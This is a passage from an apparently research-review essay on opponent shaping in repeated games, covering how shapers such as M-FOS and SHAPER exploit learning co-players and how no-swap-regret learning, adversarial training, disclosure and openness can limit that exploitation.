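| The step size is 0.1 | 62.5% | 0.025 |
| The step size is 0.02 | 100% | 0.120 |
| Either is equally likely | 71% | 0.042 |

A shaper that knew the step size each time would average 0.0725, so keeping it secret cuts the shaper's gain by 43%, though the shaper still wins. Randomising helps here because the two step sizes call for different play.

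In the prisoner's dilemma, the best strategies against fast and slow learners conflict much less. Factor-3 extortion and tit-for-tat both give a learner that follows its own reward a reason to cooperate, whatever its step size. A random step size would mainly make it harder for the shaper to judge when to switch from teaching to exploiting.

A shaper with memory can also work out during the game which rule it is facing, much as SHAPER detected that a learner had stopped updating. The learner could prevent this by choosing a new rule at random after every update. But it would then in effect follow a single rule with random steps, and a shaper could practise against that rule in the usual way. M-FOS's policy gradient works whether the co-player's updates are random or predictable, as long as the probabilities stay the same.

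Tests against unfamiliar learners fit this reasoning fairly well. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, SHAPER lost most of its advantage over an unfamiliar learner in matching pennies. It still exploited that learner in the prisoner's dilemma, as DUOS did with an unusually fast learner.

In the task with two squares, Dezfouli and colleagues found that each adversary did much worse against the kind of learner it hadn't trained on. The adversary trained on the copy of human behaviour got Q-learners to choose the target 55.2% of the time, and the adversary trained on Q-learners got the copy of human behaviour to choose it 58.1% of the time. Each had reached more than 73% against the kind of learner it trained on. The best ways to steer these two kinds of learner seem to conflict.

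All these shapers were tested against a learning rule that was missing from their training. A shaper trained on both kinds of learner would probably do better, but none of these experiments measured by how much. Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the co-players' starting policies but not their learning rule.

### When planning is too hard

Even a learner that hides nothing may be hard to exploit optimally. The hardness result of Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (October 2026) builds on one that Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman proved for multiplicative weights in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025). In both, the optimiser knows the payoffs and the learner's exact rule, but unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee for every game a payoff within a certain fixed amount per round of what the best sequence of actions would earn.

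The 2025 proof starts from a version of the travelling salesman problem where every distance between cities is 1 or 2 and the goal is to find the shortest round trip through them all. Assos and colleagues construct a game in which the optimiser's actions stand for journeys between cities. An algorithm that could always find a nearly optimal sequence of actions could also find a nearly shortest trip, which is known to be hard.

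Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis let the optimiser choose its actions at random, with any probabilities. This makes the best commitment easy to calculate in one-shot games, but it doesn't help in the repeated problem, where the optimiser still can't efficiently match even the best sequence of single actions.

These theorems offer a learner little practical protection, because a shaper needs only a profitable sequence, not the best one. The loss the proofs guarantee may also be very small. Assos and colleagues rely on a travelling salesman result that rules out only algorithms that always come within about one part in 534 of the shortest trip. They also cite an efficient algorithm for games in which each player has two actions, which most shaping experiments use.

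Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that in zero-sum games an optimiser can plan well simply by playing its best response to the learner's current probabilities in each round. This earns at least the value of the game, the amount the optimiser could guarantee against any opponent. The learner's regret limits how much more any other sequence of moves could earn, so against a no-regret learner the average gap per round between this method and the best sequence approaches zero.

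How much an optimiser can win beyond the value of the game depends on the learner's step size η. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) proves that against a learner with a known rule, this excess over T rounds can reach the order of the larger of 1/η and ηT. The first term matters when the learner is slow to abandon bad actions, and the second when it keeps reacting late to changes in the optimiser's play. Over 10,000 rounds, a step size of 0.01 makes both terms 100, while a step size of 0.1 or 0.001 makes the larger term 1,000. A learner with a well-chosen step size can therefore limit its losses in these games even if the optimiser knows that step size.

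### More players

Nearly all the experiments so far had two players. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) tested SHAPER in four games with groups of three to five players. In most tests, one SHAPER played against naive learners that all updated after every episode. SHAPER exploited its co-players in every three-player game, but its success varied with four or five players. It had most difficulty in the stag hunt and in a game about a shared resource, where cooperating is worthwhile only if enough players cooperate.

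A single shaper loses influence as the number of learners grows. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 point by defecting and 2 points for each other player who cooperates. Suppose the shaper cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the other players who cooperated in the last round. A lone learner gives up 1 point by cooperating and gets 2 back. With two learners, each one's cooperation raises the shaper's probability of cooperating by only a half, so the learner gets 1 point back on average and breaks even. With four learners, it gets back only half a point on average, so it does better by defecting.

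The shaper could instead cooperate only when everyone else does. Each learner's choice would then determine whether the shaper cooperates, but only when all the others were cooperating, so the shaper would struggle to get cooperation started.

More players can also increase the amount of practice a shaper needs. The number of players is in the exponent of the bound by Fung and colleagues, so adding a third player to matching pennies would make each extra remembered round multiply the bound by 64 instead of 16.

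The share of players who must cooperate matters as well as the number of players. In the shared-resource game, three players had to cooperate in both the four-player and the five-player versions. If everyone chose at random, they would succeed 31% of the time with four players and 50% with five, so the larger group finds cooperation more easily. Duque and colleagues also say that Advantage Alignment works with more than two agents.

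The setting usually determines how many others a learner plays with, so the learner has little control over that number. The table returns to the five things the learner could try to hide.

| What the learner withholds | What this costs a shaper | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its current parameters | Usually little, if the shaper can watch it play | Hiding its policy from M-FOS raised the naive learner's score by 0.75 points per round, but DUOS exploited it without seeing the policy (Lee and colleagues) |
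| Its learning rule | Little when one strategy works on many rules, and much more when the best strategies conflict | Adversaries trained on the wrong kind of learner fell from over 73% to between 55% and 58% (Dezfouli and colleagues) |
| Its rewards | Possibly most of the gain, if its behaviour hides them too | No optimiser can reach its Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner, but it can against some narrower classes (Zhang and colleagues) |
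| Its actions | The ability to adapt to this particular learner, though a plan made in advance can still work | An adversary that saw no responses raised people's errors from 9.5 to 11.7 (Dezfouli and colleagues) |
| Practice against it | Potentially the most, unless the shaper can simulate the learner or copy it from records | SHAPER trained for at least five million trials (Khan and colleagues), but an adversary trained only on a copy steered new people (Dezfouli and colleagues) |

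## What protects a learner better than secrecy, and what does secrecy cost?

A learner that depends on hiding something is exposed as soon as the secret gets out. Cryptographers faced the same problem. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon later assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used." Kerckhoffs's principle still allows a small secret that its owner can easily replace, such as the key to a modern cipher whose design is public.

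In matching pennies, a player that picks heads or tails with equal probability meets this standard. It can publish its whole program and needs to hide only the next flip of its coin, which is new each round. A learner's parameters work poorly as a secret key because its moves gradually reveal them and it can't replace them without changing how it plays.

In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply Kerckhoffs's principle to AI. They accept that hiding a well-built design can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy because it gives the owner a false sense of security and keeps out people who would have found and reported flaws.

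Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, turn the second point into a mathematical model. Hackers choose which systems to examine, and closed systems take more effort to examine than open ones. Malicious hackers usually gain more from a flaw than well-meaning ones do, so they are more willing to make that effort. With enough hackers, a closed system is therefore more likely than an open one to have its flaws found first by someone who will exploit them. The proof assumes that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems with no effort, and it does not carry over directly if everyone has to make a little effort.

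*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) disputes Kerckhoffs's principle on the grounds that letting attackers probe a system freely gives them an advantage.

### A precedent from image recognition

An earlier episode of this kind in machine learning involved adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. The standard attack calculates how the model's error changes with each part of the input and uses this gradient to choose the alterations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, seven of which relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker.

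The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways they did this. Some defences included steps that have no derivative, some added randomness, and some used such long chains of calculation that the gradient vanished or exploded. The harmful inputs still existed, and the attacks developed in the 2018 work got round each kind of defence.

According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a strong sign of a hidden gradient is that attacks without access to the model's internals succeed where attacks with access fail. Opponent shaping shows a similar pattern. Hiding a learner's parameters stops LOLA from calculating its shaping term, but SHAPER doesn't need that term because it finds its strategy by trial and error. Adding noise may not help much either. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports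 that defences based on random noise often seem strong because they hide gradients, and that they remain open to attacks designed for them.

The comparison has limits because an attacker who can query an image classifier can try many inputs on a model that stays fixed, while a shaper has to play against a learner that changes as they play.

### No-swap-regret learning

Some learning algorithms limit what an opponent can gain, even if the opponent knows everything about the algorithm except its next random choice. The most important are no-swap-regret algorithms. Ordinary regret compares a learner's total payoff with what one fixed action would have earned. Swap regret also measures, for each action the learner used, how much more it could have earned by playing a different action in those rounds.

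The difference matters in the earlier game, where the optimiser played Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The learner played Left in the first half and Right in almost all of the second.

| What the learner could have done | Its total over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| What it did | About 0 |
| Left in every round | −495 |
| Middle in every round | 0 |
| Right in every round | 0 |
| Middle in the rounds where it played Right, otherwise the same | About 495 |

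No fixed action would have done better, so the learner has almost no ordinary regret. Its swap regret is about half a point per round, because Middle was the best reply to Bottom throughout the second half.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains how a no-swap-regret learner escapes this exploitation. The learner keeps a separate tally for the rounds in which it played each action. When it moves to Right, the tally for Right starts from zero, so the 500 points that Middle lost in the first half no longer count. After the optimiser plays Bottom once, Middle is already a point ahead. If the learner reacts at once, the optimiser gets −2 in nearly every remaining round, and its plan loses almost 1 per round on average instead of earning almost 1.

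Deng and colleagues prove that against any no-swap-regret learner, an optimiser earns at most

VT + o(T)

over T rounds, where V is its Stackelberg value. To see why, sort the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, that action must be close to the best response to the optimiser's average play, or swapping it would have paid. The optimiser could have obtained the same response by committing to that average play, so no group can be worth much more than V per round to it. Mean-based learners, such as multiplicative weights, have no such cap in general, which is why the plan above worked on one.

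The cap can take many rounds to hold the optimiser's average payoff near the Stackelberg value, V. In Hartline's version, the optimiser averages at most V + C·r per round, where r is the learner's swap regret per round and C depends on the game and can be very large. Suppose the optimiser gets 1 when it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner gets 0.01 when it answers Up with Right, and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0. But if the optimiser always plays Up and the learner plays Left in half the rounds, the optimiser averages 0.5 even though the learner's swap regret is only 0.005 per round.

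Deng and colleagues show that ordinary no-regret learning is enough to protect the learner in games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, and in games where the learner has only two actions. With two actions, the gain from swapping them equals the gain from always playing one plus the gain from always playing the other, so if neither of those gains is large, the gain from swapping can't be large either.

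Matching pennies meets both conditions. Under Hartline's bound for multiplicative weights, a learner that uses this method for 10,000 rounds loses at most 0.033 points per round on average against any opponent. SHAPER won 0.9 points per round in the same game from naive learners, which followed their reward gradient after each episode and had no such guarantee. Their losses are therefore better evidence about the choice of learning rule than about what SHAPER could see.

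### What the cap leaves open

A Stackelberg value can itself be bad for the learner. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' version of Chicken, it gives the optimiser 3, the highest payoff in the game, and the learner 1. No-swap-regret learning does not prevent this.

The guarantee can also make cooperation impossible. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that applies it round by round has to defect nearly always, whatever its co-player does. This holds the optimiser to about 1 per round, but the learner also defects against tit-for-tat and gets about 1 where cooperating would have earned it 3. Whether that is a fault depends on whom cooperation harms. Hartline discusses sellers whose pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high together, and a regulator may prefer algorithms that can't sustain this.

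A learner that treats each complete game as one move can cooperate again, but the cap on an optimiser's payoff then becomes the Stackelberg value of this larger game. That value includes everything the optimiser could gain by committing to a conditional strategy. The optimiser can't lead the learner through a sequence of policies to something worse, but the learner still gives in to extortion.

In games with several moves, a learner also needs a stronger guarantee than ordinary swap regret. A random plan can be a mixture of definite plans in more than one way, so it is unclear which plan a swap should replace. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues solve this in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) with "profile swap regret", which they calculate from the two players' average joint play. They prove that keeping it low is necessary and sufficient to stop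 an opponent from beating its Stackelberg value by manipulating the learner. They also give an algorithm whose running time grows moderately with the size of the game.

That would be hard to use in the experiments described so far. A 20-round match of the prisoner's dilemma has 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, possible histories before its last round. The learner would also need to know how its co-player would have answered moves the learner never made, but an ordinary player sees only the moves actually played.

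Another gap appears when there are several learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers in an online marketplace whose owner wants to profit from how their algorithms learn. Even if every seller has no swap regret, the owner may gain by manipulating them as a group. The paper constructs algorithms that prevent this, but the sellers must know one another's payoffs and, in every round, calculate a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. It also proves that no efficient method exists for games in general, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. If the sellers could share random numbers that the owner can't see, the problem would reduce to the case of one learner. A little secrecy therefore helps here, but it only has to cover random numbers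 that can be replaced, and the sellers must still know one another's payoffs.

### Announcing the learning rule

A learner can also benefit from revealing its algorithm. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) studies a learner that commits to an algorithm and reveals it to the optimiser before play begins. The learner knows its own payoffs but has only a list of the payoffs the optimiser might have, with a probability for each. The optimiser then chooses the sequence of moves that gives it the highest payoff.

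A learner that restricts itself to no-regret algorithms can efficiently calculate the best one to announce. The calculation relies on each algorithm's "menu", the set of long-run outcomes that an optimiser can bring about against it. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, and every other no-regret algorithm has that menu plus some extra outcomes. The learner can therefore add outcomes that are good for it and that some types of optimiser will choose. If the optimiser departs from the agreed sequence, the learner can go back to no-swap-regret play.

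In Chicken this doesn't help. The shared menu already contains the outcome in which the optimiser goes straight and the learner swerves, and no addition can be worth more to the optimiser than the 3 it gets there. If the learner gives up its regret guarantee, it could instead announce that it will always go straight. An optimiser that treats this as binding will swerve, and the learner gets 3. If the optimiser doesn't read the announcement, or has already made the same commitment, both crash and lose 5 per round.

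Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider also show how to find nearly optimal algorithms without the no-regret requirement when the game is small or the list of possible optimisers is short. They give evidence that the problem is hard otherwise. In all these results, the learner benefits when the optimiser understands its algorithm, because the optimiser can't respond to a commitment it can't see.

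### Training against exploiters that can read the policy

There are no comparable theorems for learners like DUOS, but a developer can train one against opponents that have more information than real ones would. After DUOS's initial training, Lee and colleagues ran six more rounds. In each round, they held the DUOS rule fixed while training an exploiter against it, then trained DUOS further against a mixture of opponents, 30% of them exploiters. The exploiter read DUOS's current probabilities before each match and then chose its own policy.

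To measure the effect, they trained new exploiters against both the original rule and the rule this process produced. Exploitability is how much more an exploiter earns than a reference strategy does. The reference strategy is random play in matching pennies and tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Game | Exploitability before | Exploitability after | Runs in which it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
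| Matching pennies | 0.376 | 0.144 | 10 of 10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.106 | 0.078 | 3 of 5 |

In matching pennies, the exploiter's gain fell by 62%. DUOS also narrowly beat M-FOS, M-FOS-H and SHAPER, all of which it had previously lost to. The change in the prisoner's dilemma is small enough to be due to chance.

This is good evidence that a learner can become harder to exploit without hiding its policy, but DUOS is far from immune. An exploiter still wins 0.144 points per round in a game where a player that chooses at random loses nothing. A better exploiter might win more, because the figure comes from only one search. The later rule had also received more training overall, so some of the improvement may not come from the exploiters.

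Results in Chicken show why low exploitability should not be the only goal. The DUOS rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma had an exploitability of 0.020 in Chicken, compared with 0.885 for a rule trained on Chicken itself. The Chicken rule was easier to exploit because it had learned the better reply to an opponent that kept going straight, which was to swerve.

### Disclosure, punishment and refusal

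The Cooperative AI Foundation's article on M-FOS proposes several further defences, including disclosing weaknesses in learning algorithms, as security researchers do with software. Hall and colleagues describe the usual practice, in which a researcher tells the developer privately and publishes after allowing time for a fix. Nobody seems to have tested how well disclosure would work against shaping. A developer can often fix a software bug without changing what the program is for, but a naive learner is vulnerable because it follows its reward, which is what its owner wants it to do.

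The foundation also suggests training learners against M-FOS, much as Lee and colleagues later did with their exploiters. It warns that if protection requires ever more sophisticated learners, those who can't afford the computing power will be exposed. It also suggests that everyone adopt M-FOS, since copies of it cooperate if they have trained with each other.

A learner could instead try to detect extortion. Against a co-player that always cooperates, Press and Dyson's factor-3 extortioner defects in 4 of every 11 rounds, while tit-for-tat never does, so a few dozen rounds of steady cooperation would usually be enough to tell them apart. This test would miss a shaper that behaves well at first, as M-FOS did. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* warns that harmful behaviour among agents can be hard to detect from records of their interactions, although that warning is mainly about covert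 coordination.

A learner that detects extortion could punish it by accepting a loss to impose a larger one on the extortioner. The foundation's article says some people do this, but the artificial learners that M-FOS trained with did not, except possibly other copies of M-FOS. Lee and colleagues' Chicken results give an idea of how much a learner loses by refusing to yield when the other side doesn't respond.

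| DUOS rule | DUOS's reward per round | M-FOS's reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Chicken, swerves | 0.98 | 3.87 |
| Trained on the prisoner's dilemma, usually crashes | 0.11 | 0.30 |

M-FOS lost about four times as much as DUOS by refusing to yield, but it kept going straight because it had trained only against learners that give way. Punishment might work on a shaper that is still training or that met such resistance in training, but this experiment included neither.

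The article's remaining proposals are to refuse further interaction and to report exploitation to a trusted authority. None of the experiments described here tests either proposal. Refusing to interact makes sense only if the learner can do better elsewhere than under extortion.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes a learner harder to check. Its owner may not know that it is exploitable, and outside researchers who could find out have less information about it. Hall and colleagues note the criticism that studying an AI system only through its inputs and outputs makes it harder to find design changes that would fix a problem.

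A learner can keep its parameters private and still give some evidence that it is safe. Hartline describes how a regulator could estimate a pricing algorithm's swap regret from a record of its behaviour, which would show whether it had the protection described above. If the record shows only the results of prices the seller charged, the regulator also needs to know how likely the algorithm was to try other prices. However, the same record can help an observer infer the learner's payoffs.

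Secrecy can also rule out some forms of cooperation that depend on players reading each other's code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described one, called program equilibrium, that lets two players cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma they play only once. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player that switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

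In this version, even a trivial difference in the code ends cooperation. Each player must also be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run. If the agent is a neural network, reading its parameters may not be enough to predict what it will do.

The evidence is mixed on whether openness helps learning agents cooperate. Reading each other's parameters helped LOLA agents cooperate in the original, faulty version of the Coin Game, but made little difference to POLA agents. Weis and colleagues' agents cooperated when they had to infer what kind of co-player they faced, and defected when they were given a description of it. Openness allows agents to reach agreements if they can make their cooperation depend on what they read, but agents that use the information only to find their own best response may cooperate less.
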